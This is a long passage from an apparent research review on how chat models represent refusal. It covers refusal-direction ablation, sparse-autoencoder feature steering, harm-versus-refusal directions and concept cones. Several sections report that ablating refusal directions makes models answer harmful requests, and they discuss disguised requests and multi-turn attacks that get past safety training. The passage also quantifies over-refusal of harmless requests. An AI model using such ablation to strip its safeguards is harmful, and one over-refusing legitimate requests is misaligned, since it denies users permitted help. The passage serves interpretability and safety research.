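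Ablating the refusal direction avoids this difficulty if the backups write along it, because the ablation removes that component whichever feature wrote it. This may be one reason ablating the direction often works better than ablating individual features. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B, however, Kissane and colleagues' single chat-trained feature reduced refusals slightly more than the direction did.

The features Prakash and colleagues found may not be backups for refusal. In Llama, about three-quarters of them became active after the others were ablated, but nearly always on the marker at the start of the text, where activations are abnormally large anyway. About 31% of the features in Llama also had descriptions related to punctuation or programming. Ablating many features at once may have activated these features just by disturbing the model.

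To test whether the features can cause refusal, Prakash and colleagues raised them on that first token while the model answered harmless requests. Gemma described meditation as potentially harmful. When they raised the features further, it called meditation illegal and declined to answer. This suggests that at least some of the features are related to refusal. In Llama, the same test produced only broken sentences that repeated the word "no".

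### Raising a single feature

Backups are less of a problem when the aim is to increase refusals, because a single feature may be enough. The main difficulty is side effects. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) measured these in Phi-3 Mini, using an SAE with 24,576 features trained on the output of the model's sixth layer.

The researchers chose the feature without using the refusal direction. They recorded which features were active on at least two tokens while the model refused one harmful request, which left fewer than 100 candidates. They then raised the activations of candidates one at a time on 250 other requests to see which increased refusals. Several did, and they picked the one with the strongest and most consistent effect.

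In the main experiment, they held this feature at a fixed value throughout, whatever the request. They tried two values, 10 and 12, and compared them with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before responding:

| Measure | No steering | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
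| Harmful requests refused (XSTest) | 90.5% | 96.5% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Correct on MMLU (general knowledge) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Correct on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 65.0% | 67.2% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| Correct on GSM8K (school mathematics) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

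The feature makes the model more likely to refuse in general, largely regardless of whether the request is harmful. On WildGuard, which includes harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safety training, the lower setting of 10 raised refusals of harmful requests by 32 percentage points and refusals of harmless requests by nearly 35. Raising the setting from 10 to 12 added another 5 points on harmful requests and 28 on harmless ones.

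The losses on the three knowledge and reasoning tests are harder to explain. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to those tests, so the losses came from wrong answers. On MMLU, where each question has four options, the model had become much more likely to choose C. Steering affected every category of question, including mathematics.

The losses seem to come mainly from this way of steering and not from anything particular to refusal. Holding a feature at a high value on every token puts the model in a state that it would rarely or never reach by itself. To test whether the losses were specific to refusal, the researchers also raised a feature for Western philosophy. The model then brought up philosophy in answer to unrelated questions, and its accuracy on the same tests fell too, in some cases by more than with the refusal feature. In one reply, it claimed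 that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The model may also use the refusal feature for other tasks, which could explain part of the loss.

The same problem occurs in Llama 3.1 8B as in Phi-3. Raising a refusal feature increased refusals of harmful WildGuard requests from 59.8% to 80.0% but lowered accuracy on MMLU from 68.0% to 59.1%. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a request as possibly unsafe, which would leave most conversations unaffected.

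They did not compare the feature with the refusal direction, so we can't tell from their results whether adding the direction would have harmed performance less for the same increase in refusals. They did compare it with a system prompt that asked the model to be careful. In a test of harmful conversations spread over several turns, attacks succeeded 55.9% of the time without steering, 32.6% with the feature at 12, and 29.4% with the system prompt. The prompt also had almost no effect on MMLU scores. For this model and this kind of attack, the prompt worked at least as well as steering.

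### Using the direction to choose a layer

He and colleagues combined the two approaches in 2026, using the refusal direction to decide where to steer and then choosing a feature by its activity and effects. They found the refusal directions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B in the usual way, leaving out the last fifth of the layers, where a direction might affect only the wording of refusals, as Kazei's feature seems to.

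At the layer the refusal direction came from, the researchers tried each feature that was active on at least five tokens of a sample refusal and kept the most effective one. They did not otherwise use the direction to choose the feature, so a feature chosen this way may not be close to it.

Adding each model's chosen feature changed the share of requests it refused as follows:

| Model | Requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
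| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | XSTest | 59.5% → 76.0% | 4.4% → 9.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WildGuard | 26.3% → 40.1% | 4.3% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Mixed | 41.7% → 66.7% | 0.9% → 10.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | XSTest | 68.5% → 95.0% | 3.2% → 51.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | WildGuard | 40.5% → 54.9% | 4.4% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed | 76.0% → 93.0% | 0.8% → 28.5% |

In the smaller model, the feature was fairly selective on two of the three sets, raising refusals of harmful requests much more than refusals of harmless ones. In the larger model, Qwen3-4B, refusals of harmless requests rose more than refusals of harmful ones on every set. This is partly because the model already refused most harmful requests in two of the sets, which left less room for an increase. Even so, it ended up refusing half of XSTest's harmless requests, which makes it of little practical use.

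As a control, He and colleagues steered with a randomly chosen feature, and refusals almost disappeared. On the mixed set, Qwen3-4B went from refusing 76.0% of harmful requests to 1.2%. The researchers counted refusals by matching phrases, so a model that produced nonsense would also score close to zero, and they think random steering disrupts the model indiscriminately. The drop therefore doesn't show that the random feature works against refusal. Strong pushes along the chosen feature also made refusals vanish. The control does show that pushing in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to cause refusals, but a random feature that left the replies coherent would have been a better comparison.

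### Steering with a group of aligned features

A single feature usually has a low cosine with the refusal direction, but a group of features can cover more of it. In *EmoRSS*, Miao and colleagues used such a group to reduce over-refusal of requests with emotional wording. They used a probe's weights as the refusal direction and selected the 32 features with the highest absolute cosines with it. The decoder directions of these features span what they call the refusal subspace, the set of all vectors that combinations of the 32 directions can produce.

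To check that the subspace affects refusal, they kept only the part of the refusal direction that lies within it and rescaled that part to the direction's original length. They then pushed activations by the same amount along each of the two vectors, and along random directions and directions from random subspaces. Without any push, Llama 3.1 8B refused 17.2% of harmless requests and Qwen3-8B refused 6.3%. With a push, they refused:

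| Push along | Llama, towards refusal | Llama, away | Qwen, towards refusal | Qwen, away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal direction | 24.0% | 6.3% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Part within the subspace | 32.8% | 3.9% | 11.7% | 3.1% |
| Random direction | 15.6% | 11.5% | 8.9% | 8.3% |
| Random subspace | 17.7% | 11.5% | 9.4% | 7.7% |

In both models, the part within the subspace had more effect than the whole direction. This is surprising if the direction controls refusal and the features only approximate it. A likely reason is that a probe trained on a few hundred requests picks up many small differences that help it classify them but the model doesn't use. The 32 features can't represent most of those differences, so restricting the direction to the subspace removes them. If so, SAE features can improve a poor estimate of the refusal direction.

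However, the Qwen results are weak. The whole direction did no better than a random one on Qwen, and the validation set contains only 256 requests, including the harmful ones, so a difference of three percentage points is only a few replies.

The method itself doesn't push along the refusal direction at all. Miao and colleagues encode a calm and an emotional version of each request, average the change in each selected feature's activation, and add up the features' decoder directions with those changes as weights:

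$$v = \sum_{j \in J} \Delta_j\, d_j$$

Here $J$ is the set of 32 features and $\Delta_j$ is the average change in feature $j$ when the wording becomes emotional. The sum $v$ is computed in the same way as $r_{\text{SAE}}$, but only over the selected features and with emotional and calm requests in place of harmful and harmless ones. Subtracting $v$ just before the model begins its reply should undo the effect of the emotional wording, to the extent that the effect comes from these features.

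Subtracting $v$ at its natural size undid only part of the effect. In Llama, emotional wording had raised refusals of harmless requests from 17.2% to 21.4%, and the subtraction lowered them to 18.8%. In Qwen, the wording had raised them from 6.3% to 22.9%, and the subtraction lowered them to 18.0%, which left more than two-thirds of the increase.

The researchers got a larger reduction by subtracting many times the natural amount. Refusals of harmless emotional requests then fell to 7.3% in both models, while compliance with harmful requests stayed at zero in Llama and rose from 0.5% to 2.1% in Qwen. Llama refuses 17.2% of the same requests when they are worded calmly, so the larger subtraction must make the model less likely to refuse harmless requests in general, beyond reversing the effect of emotion.

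Miao and colleagues also checked whether the models had done what the users asked, since fewer refusals could just mean more vague or evasive replies. Out of 128 harmless emotional requests, Llama gave a substantive answer to 112, up from 98, and Qwen to 119, up from 110. Some replies that had acknowledged the user's feelings before answering now went straight to the answer.

Ablating a refusal direction did worse in their comparison. After the ablation, Llama refused 26.1% of harmless emotional requests, more than with no intervention, and Qwen refused 11.5%. But Llama still complied with only 3.7% of harmful requests, whereas Du and colleagues found that ablating the direction from the same model's Instruct version almost eliminated refusals. The ablation may not have worked properly in this comparison, which would make it a weak baseline.

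Removing parts of their method in Llama gives a better comparison. When they replaced the subspace with a single refusal direction at matched strength, the model still refused 17.2% of harmless emotional requests, compared with 7.3% under the full method. When they subtracted the whole emotional change instead of only the part carried by the 32 features, refusals fell to 1.6%, but MMLU accuracy dropped from 58.4% to 24.1%, about what guessing would give. With only the 32 features, accuracy was 60.3%. Selecting features by cosine therefore kept enough of the emotional change to reduce refusals and left out most of what lowered accuracy. In Qwen, the full method did lower MMLU accuracy, from 65.0% to 61.5%.

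## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The refusal direction may mix a representation of harm with a representation of the decision to refuse, because it comes from comparing harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless requests that it answers. A feature close to this direction could therefore represent harm, the decision to refuse, or both.

Take the earlier example of a model that recognises harm along (1, 0) and decides to refuse along (0, 1). Its activations on the four possible kinds of request would be:

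| | Model refuses | Model answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Harmless request | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |

Researchers usually compare harmful requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. The difference between these groups mixes harm and refusal equally. To measure refusal alone, they can compare harmless requests that the model refuses with harmless ones that it answers. Comparing harmful and harmless requests that the model answers measures harm alone.

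These cleaner comparisons need requests that the model handles wrongly, and such requests tend to be unusual in other ways. Harmless requests that models refuse often contain alarming words. For example, one request in XSTest, a test set for over-refusal, asks for the easiest way to "sever my employment with a company". A direction computed from such requests may partly represent their wording. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that over-refusal has its own, nearly perpendicular direction.

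### At the end of the request and after it

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues used all four groups to study the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the request and at the last template token before the reply. For each token and layer, they averaged the activations on refused harmful requests and on answered harmless ones. They then checked which average the other two groups were closer to:

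$$s(x) = \cos(x, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(x, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

Here $x$ is the activation for one request and each $\mu$ is an average. If the activations mainly reflect harm, $s$ should be positive for harmful requests that the model answers and negative for harmless requests that it refuses. If they mainly reflect refusal, the signs should be reversed.

In all three models, activations at the last token of the request grouped, on average, by whether the request was harmful, and those at the last template token grouped by whether the model refused it. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models represent harm mainly at the end of the request and refusal mainly after it.

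The averages hide a lot of variation between requests. The researchers also used $s$ at the last token of the request, averaged over layers, to classify individual requests as harmful or harmless:

| Model | Refused harmless requests classified correctly | Answered harmful requests classified correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 91.6% | 54.6% |

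The first column supports the conclusion, because it suggests that models often refuse harmless requests without representing them as harmful. The second column supports it less, because more than 40% of the harmful requests that Llama 3 and Qwen2 answered looked harmless at this token. The models may have answered these requests because they did not recognise the harm, in which case the answers are not examples of recognition without refusal.

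Another of their results suggests that the last template token also carries information about harm. After further training made the models answer harmful requests, Zhao and colleagues computed the difference in activations at that token between harmful and harmless requests, both of which the models now answered. If the token represented only refusal, this difference should have had little to do with refusing, yet adding it to harmless requests still caused many refusals. They take this as a sign that the further training changed the models' behaviour more than their representations, but a direction that still contained information about harm would also explain it.

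### Asking the model about harm

Zhao and colleagues then computed a difference in means at each of the two tokens. They call the difference at the end of the request the harmfulness direction and the difference at the last template token the refusal direction. In Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

Both directions can cause refusals. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction made the model refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse up to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models, which suggests that recognising harm is not always enough to make a model refuse.

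To tell the directions apart, the researchers used a task in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. Pushing the model towards recognising harm should produce "Certainly", while pushing it towards refusing should produce "No", which resembles a refusal.

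Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests changed answers from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from harmful requests changed them from "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction to harmless requests generally left the answer at "No", and subtracting it from harmful requests did not change the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

The harmfulness direction can't simply be another refusal direction, because adding a refusal direction would have favoured "No". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Adding it could raise the model's assessment of harm while also making "No" more likely. These effects would oppose each other, so an unchanged "No" doesn't show that the assessment stayed the same.

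Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, but they added the refusal direction to every input token, including the template after the question. When they left the refusal direction out of the question and template, it had almost no effect. Part of the contrast may therefore come from where they added each direction.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* repeated this kind of test in 2026 with mixed results. Adding a harm direction reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. But in a stricter test on Llama, which matched the lengths of the vectors and included a random direction for comparison, the harm direction reversed no judgements and pushed the replies towards "safe".

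### Two concepts or two positions

A low cosine between the harmfulness and refusal directions doesn't necessarily mean that they represent different concepts. Zhao and colleagues computed both directions mainly from refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, and changed only which token they used for each. The model could represent one concept differently at the two tokens.

The 2026 paper illustrates the problem in gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model's harm direction at the end of the request had a cosine of 0.16 with a refusal direction from later in the text. When both directions came from the end of the request, the cosine was 0.98 after standardising the activations. The paper warns that a cosine this high is almost guaranteed in the second comparison, because the two directions come from overlapping sets of requests.

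In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the harm and refusal directions in every layer of two other chat models. In Qwen2.5 7B, their cosine similarity stayed between 0.05 and 0.17 in most layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the directions were closest around layer 12 of 32 and furthest apart in the late layers. Yeo and colleagues took their refusal direction for that model from a layer next to where the two were closest, so it may overlap considerably with the harm direction.

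Chua and colleagues also computed harmfulness and refusal directions from the first tokens of the reply. This gives two directions for each concept, which helps separate the effect of concept from that of position. In the late layers of Llama, the two harmfulness directions were aligned, as were the two refusal directions. Harmfulness and refusal directions from different positions were nearly perpendicular. Position alone therefore does not explain the low cosines, because it would have made directions for the same concept diverge too.

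The same comparison gives less support in Qwen. In one late layer, each concept's direction in the request had a cosine of only about 0.3 with its direction in the reply. Within the reply, the harmfulness and refusal directions had a cosine of 0.69 with each other. The directions in that part of Qwen therefore seem to depend more on position than on concept.

*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found only weak alignment between harmfulness directions and directions that separate successful from failed attacks. It describes harmfulness and refusal as "partially distinct", but the directions separating attack outcomes are only loosely comparable with the refusal direction, because an attack can fail without a refusal, for example when the reply is useless.

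### Features that lead to the refusal direction

If models recognise harm before they decide to refuse, some early features should increase later activation along the refusal direction without pointing along it themselves. In *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) used public SAEs to look for such features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B.

They measured $R$, the distance that a middle-layer activation at the last template token extends along the refusal direction. They then calculated the gradient of $R$ with respect to the activations in an early layer. To see what the gradient adds to the decoder cosine, we can write the middle-layer activation as the early-layer one plus everything that the layers in between add to it:

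$$R = \hat{r} \cdot \left(x_T + F(x_1, \ldots, x_T)\right)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_T$ are the early-layer activations at each token, $T$ is the last token, and $F$ is the total that the intervening layers add at that token. If we raise feature $i$ slightly at every token, $R$ changes at the rate

$$\hat{r} \cdot d_i + \sum_{j=1}^{T} \hat{r} \cdot (J_j\, d_i)$$

where $J_j$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$ with respect to $x_j$. If $d_i$ has length 1, the first term is the feature's cosine with the refusal direction. The second term is the effect of everything the later layers do in response to the feature, at any token, and the decoder cosine misses all of it.

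For example, an infectious-disease feature that is active on the word "bacteria" could have such an effect if attention carried its output to the last token.

Lee and colleagues ranked features by this total rate. They did so for three requests that they had written to be close to the border between answering and refusing. The model normally answered all three. After the researchers raised one of the highest-ranked features, it refused:

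| Request | Feature raised | What the refusal was about |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content | Sexually explicit material |
| Running a lab experiment on a new bacteria | Infectious disease | A "potentially dangerous pathogen" |
| Getting a client to pay for a service | Scam | How to scam people |

They raised the features only while the model processed the request, so the features could affect the reply only through how the model had processed the request. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on $R$. For the hugging request, the features that would lower $R$ most included ones for social gestures, farewells and greetings, so the method also finds features that make a request look harmless.

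A reader of the post objected that a model may decide to refuse first and make up a reason afterwards, so its stated reason is only circumstantial evidence of why it refused. The reply accepted that models do this but pointed out that the reasons matched the raised features.

The gradient and the refusals themselves are better evidence than the match that the features can lead to refusal. Raising a disease feature could make the model mention disease in any reply, just as raising the Western philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini brought philosophy into unrelated answers. Some of the wording also comes from the request. When Lee and colleagues added the refusal direction to the bacteria request, the model warned that many bacteria cause serious illness, even though they had not raised a disease feature.

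In reply to another reader, Lee and colleagues said that the three requests were "very cherry-picked" and that the method probably gives less interpretable features for requests further from the border. They also expect it to work less well on requests that the model already refuses, where $R$ may be so high that small changes make little difference.

A high rank also doesn't mean that a feature is active. The gradient estimates what would happen if the feature's activation increased, and the model answered all three requests without intervention. The experiment therefore shows that features for harmful concepts can cause refusal, but not that they do so when a model refuses an ordinary harmful request.

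### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo and colleagues tested that second claim on harmful requests that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B usually refuse. They used their combined cosine and attribution method to find one set of features for each of seven categories of request, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in all seven sets. The researchers labelled these common features "refusal" and the others "harm".

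The labels are based on the effects of suppressing each group of features while holding the other at its original values. Suppressing the common features weakened refusal more than suppressing the category-specific ones, even within the category the specific features came from. In Llama, suppressing only the specific features had little effect.

To test whether the specific features contribute to refusal by activating the common ones, Yeo and colleagues suppressed the specific features and measured the relative fall in the common features' activity at the template tokens:

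$$\frac{A - A'}{A}$$

Here $A$ is the activity of the common features in an ordinary run and $A'$ is their activity after the suppression. The researchers also measured how much the probability that the reply begins with "I", as in "I cannot", fell. For comparison, they suppressed a random set of features 100 times as large:

| Features suppressed | Gemma, fall in refusal features | Gemma, fall in probability of "I" | Llama, fall in refusal features | Llama, fall in probability of "I" |
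| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm features | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Random features | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

Suppressing the harm features roughly halved the activity of the refusal features in both models. Because later layers can't affect earlier ones, at least some of the harm features must come before some of the refusal features. We would expect this order if the model recognises harm first and then decides to refuse.

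The sizes of the effects are less certain. Yeo and colleagues suppressed features by multiplying their activations, which does nothing to an inactive feature. Their control used randomly chosen features, most of which are inactive on any given request. Unrelated features that were as active as the harm features would have been a better control. They also pushed the harm features below zero, although SAE activations are never negative, so the fall of about half may exceed what the features normally contribute.

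*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* provides separate evidence without using SAEs. It took matched pairs of requests that call for opposite moral judgements and replaced parts of one request's activations with the corresponding parts from the other. Replacing only the part along a harm direction reproduced 33% of the full effect on refusal in OLMo 3 and 59% in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding further directions for moral content raised the figure to 85% in Llama but did not raise it in OLMo. In both models, harm is a substantial input to refusal but not the only one. The OLMo result comes from only 42 pairs, and that model rarely refuses such requests.

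Yeo and colleagues' division into common and specific features doesn't fully justify the labels "refusal" and "harm". A feature for general danger or illegality would also appear in all seven categories, and so would be labelled "refusal". One of the Llama features that the paper presents as a refusal feature is described as concerning violence and the consequences of conflict. Conversely, a refusal-related feature that appeared in only six of the categories would be labelled "harm".

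Dividing the features into harm and refusal groups may be too simple. Some features appeared in several categories but not all, and their descriptions often concerned violence, legal terms or consequences. Yeo and colleagues suggest that a model might move from harm to legality to consequences before refusing.

Harmful requests that the models answered give some support for the labels. Yeo and colleagues compared requests disguised to look harmless, which the models answered, with plain versions of the same requests, which they refused. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% less active on the disguised versions, while the harm features were only 10% less active. This is roughly what we would expect if Llama still recognised the harm but did not refuse. In Gemma, the refusal features were 73% less active and the harm features 49% less active, so the disguise seems to have affected both.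 We still need to test whether the common features are also active on harmless requests that the models refuse.

### What a high cosine can mean

Suppose that the refusal direction is the sum of two perpendicular parts, $r = a\,h + b\,q$. Here $h$ is a direction of length 1 for recognising harm, $q$ is one for deciding to refuse, and $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the two parts. A feature with a decoder direction $d$ of length 1 then has the cosine

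$$\cos(d, r) = \frac{a\,(d \cdot h) + b\,(d \cdot q)}{\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

If the harm and refusal parts of the refusal direction are orthogonal and equally large, a pure harm feature and a pure refusal feature each have a cosine of 0.71 with that direction. A feature with a cosine near 1 would then represent a mixture of harm and refusal. If the harm part is three times as large as the refusal part, the harm feature has a cosine of 0.95 and the refusal feature only 0.32, so the feature closer to the refusal direction would be the one less directly involved in the decision to refuse.

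Something like this may have happened in the web-text SAE for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, where the feature with the highest cosine was active on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". In Yeo and colleagues' experiments, the average cosines of the refusal features and the harm features were too close to tell the two groups apart. But the researchers selected both groups partly for their high cosines, so the gap among all features may be larger.

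Comparing a feature with separate harm and refusal directions would help only if each direction mostly represented just one of the two. A more direct check is to see when the feature is active. A refusal feature should be active when the model refuses a harmless request, and a harm feature should be active when the model answers a request it recognises as harmful. The features that Kazei found meet the first condition, because the model in that study was refusing harmless questions, but they may not contribute to refusals of harmful requests.

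## One direction, a cone or a subspace

Changing one direction is enough to control refusal in many chat models, but that result doesn't show whether other directions would work too. Since 2025, several groups have gone looking for them. Their results fit, to varying degrees, four pictures of how a model might represent the refusal of harmful requests:

| Picture | Directions that control refusal | A direction perpendicular to the best one | Removing several directions instead of one |
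| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One direction | a single one | has no effect | adds nothing |
| Cone | every positive mixture of several perpendicular directions | can work just as well | adds little |
| Subspace with a dominant axis | one strongly, others weakly or only for some requests | has a weak effect | weakens refusal further |
| Cluster | several at small angles to one another | has little effect | weakens refusal somewhat further |

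The weakest reading of "a single direction", that changing one is enough, is compatible with all four pictures. (Refusals for other reasons, such as missing information, may involve other directions again.)

### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. Instead of averaging activations and testing the result afterwards, they used optimisation to find directions that meet three conditions:

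- Removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.
- Adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, and adding more of it makes refusal more likely.
- Removing it leaves the replies to harmless requests unchanged.

The third condition penalises directions that also carry something unrelated to refusal, as a difference in means may. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating the difference in means lowered the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8, while ablating an optimised direction lowered it only to 51.4. Across the models, the optimised directions reduced TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less and were about as effective at stopping refusals. The difference in means therefore seems to include components that don't matter for refusal but that the model needs for other tasks.

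The researchers then looked for whole regions in which every direction meets the conditions. Let $b_1, \ldots, b_N$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. An $N$-dimensional concept cone is the set of all their combinations with non-negative weights:

$$\left\{\, \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\, b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0, \text{ not all zero} \right\}$$

With two directions, the cone is the quarter of a plane between them. It excludes negative weights because they would push away from refusal along some directions and could cancel the push along the others.

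Suppose a model adds the two numbers in its activation and refuses if the total exceeds 4. Harmful requests give (3, 3) and harmless ones give (0, 0).

| Direction | Total for a harmful request after removing it | Total for a harmless request after adding 5 units of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 3 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 5 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 0 | 7.1 |
| (0.71, −0.71) | 6 | 0 |

The first three directions pass both tests, and so does every other direction between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Removing any of them leaves harmless requests at (0, 0), so this model has a two-dimensional cone. The last direction gives either (1, 0) or (0, 1) a negative weight and fails both tests.

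Wollschläger and colleagues tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and measuring the effect of ablating each direction separately. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models, but the more dimensions a cone had, the more of its sampled directions worked poorly. In Gemma 2 2B, performance declined markedly at five dimensions.

Larger models seem to support cones with more dimensions. Across four Qwen 2.5 models, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, performance fell faster in the smaller models as the cone gained dimensions. The researchers suggest that longer activations leave room for more distinct directions. Each activation has 5,120 numbers in the largest of these models and 1,536 in the smallest. But even 1,536 dimensions can hold far more than five perpendicular directions, so a lack of space is probably not the whole explanation.

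Directions from the cones worked more reliably when the researchers added them than when they removed them. In Qwen 2.5, nearly all the sampled directions caused refusals when added, even those from the cones with the most dimensions.

Sampling mostly tests the inside of a cone and gives less evidence about the edges, where a cone differs most from a cluster. Two directions picked uniformly at random from a five-dimensional cone have an average cosine of 0.70 with each other, and each has an average cosine of 0.84 with the direction at the centre. The researchers partly made up for the weaker evidence at the edges by choosing cones whose edge directions all controlled refusal, when they could find such cones.

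Different directions in a cone also seem to suit different requests. In Gemma 2 2B, the team tried several directions from a four-dimensional cone on each harmful request and counted only the most effective one. For comparison, they generated the same number of replies with a single direction, so those replies differed only by chance. Using several directions stopped more refusals when there were few attempts per request, but the advantage disappeared with many attempts.

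### When perpendicular directions affect each other

The edges of a concept cone are perpendicular, so removing one of them from an activation doesn't change the activation's components along the others. The removal can still change later activations, because the layers in between may respond to input along one direction with output along another.

Suppose an early activation is (4, 1) and a later layer adds half of the first number to the second, giving (4, 3). If we remove the direction (1, 0) throughout the network, the early activation becomes (0, 1), the later layer adds 0, and the second number stays at 1. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but removing the first reduces the final activation along the second by two-thirds, from 3 to 1. The two directions could be an earlier and a later stage of the same process.

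Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference in means and ran 128 harmful requests through the model. At each layer, they measured the cosine between the last token's activation and each direction, with and without ablating the other. Ablating either direction reduced the model's later use of the other, so a cosine of 0 between two refusal directions doesn't prove that they belong to separate mechanisms.

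They therefore proposed a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $u$ and $v$ are representationally independent if, at every layer $l$ under study,

$$\cos(x^{(l)}, u) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-v}, u) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x^{(l)}, v) = \cos(x^{(l)}_{-u}, v)$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the activation in an ordinary run, and $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ is the activation when the researchers ablate $v$ throughout the network. In the example above, the directions fail this test because ablating the first changes how strongly the second is present in later layers.

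Requiring exact equality is slightly too strict, because ablating $v$ also shortens the activation, which raises its cosine with every direction perpendicular to $v$ even if no later layer reacts. If the activation has a cosine of 0.3 with $v$, the increase is about 5%, so a small change in cosine doesn't necessarily mean that the directions interact.

The team then searched for refusal directions that were close to representationally independent of the difference in means and of one another, and found several. Ablating each one stopped many more refusals than ablating a random direction, although each new direction worked less well than the ones before it. This decline could mean that the models have only a few such directions, or that the search gets harder with each added requirement.

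In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several of these directions together stopped more refusals than ablating one. Ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference in means, though more than four added little. Ablating several differences in means from different layers brought no such gain. Wollschläger and colleagues take this as evidence that the independent directions capture different aspects of refusal. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because differences in means from different layers may be nearly parallel, so ablating a second one would remove little more.

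### A dominant direction and several smaller ones

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* treats all the directions in a cone equally. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the directions a model learns from safety training are less equal. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further to refuse disguised harmful requests, such as those framed as fiction, and compared its activations before and after.

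At each layer, they fitted a linear map that turns the old activation $x$ into an approximation of the new one, $Wx + b$. If training had changed nothing, $W$ would be the identity matrix $I$, so $W - I$ describes how the change depends on the activation. Singular value decomposition splits this change into perpendicular directions, ordered by how large the change is along each. After supervised fine-tuning, one direction was enough to describe the change in each of the first ten layers. The number of directions needed then rose and peaked around layer 20.

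The largest direction, which Pan and colleagues call dominant, predicted accurately in later layers whether the model would refuse. Removing the dominant direction of layer 25 eliminated the trained model's ability to refuse. To interpret the other directions, the researchers traced which words in a request contributed most to each one, and how much each contributed to the dominant direction of layer 25. These are four of the directions in layer 14:

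| Size rank in layer 14 | Words or phrases that contribute most | Contribution to the dominant direction in layer 25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a harmful subject, such as "divisive ideologies" | 0.517 |
| 2 | "imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | −0.108 |
| 5 | mentions of ChatGPT, common in role-play requests | 0.094 |
| 6 | an offer of help combined with an imagined scenario | 0.086 |

Hypothetical wording makes refusal less likely, while signs of role-play make it more likely. The smaller directions therefore resemble the features for disease or scams that Lee and colleagues found upstream of refusal in Gemma 2 2B.

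Removing the sixth direction stopped the model from refusing one kind of disguised request but left its refusals of other kinds intact. This is the most direct evidence in the study that the smaller directions have separate roles. But the same result could also occur if requests of that kind were only just over the threshold for refusal, because any small loss of input to the dominant direction would affect them first. To rule this out, we would need a second direction whose removal stopped refusals of another kind of request but not this one.

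Pan and colleagues also removed most of the smaller directions together, and the model refused less. But the activations moved along the dominant direction away from those of harmless requests. The drop in refusals is therefore hard to explain as the model simply representing the requests as harmless, and some of it may come from disruption.

They suspect that the refusal direction found by a probe is a sum of several directions. In the earlier layers, the best of 100 directions from their decomposition predicted refusal almost as well as the probe, yet all 100 had a cosine near zero with the probe's direction. This could happen if the probe combines very many directions, since an equal mixture of 100 perpendicular directions has a cosine of only 0.1 with each. However, the best direction may predict well partly because it was picked from 100, and a direction can predict refusal without contributing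 to it.

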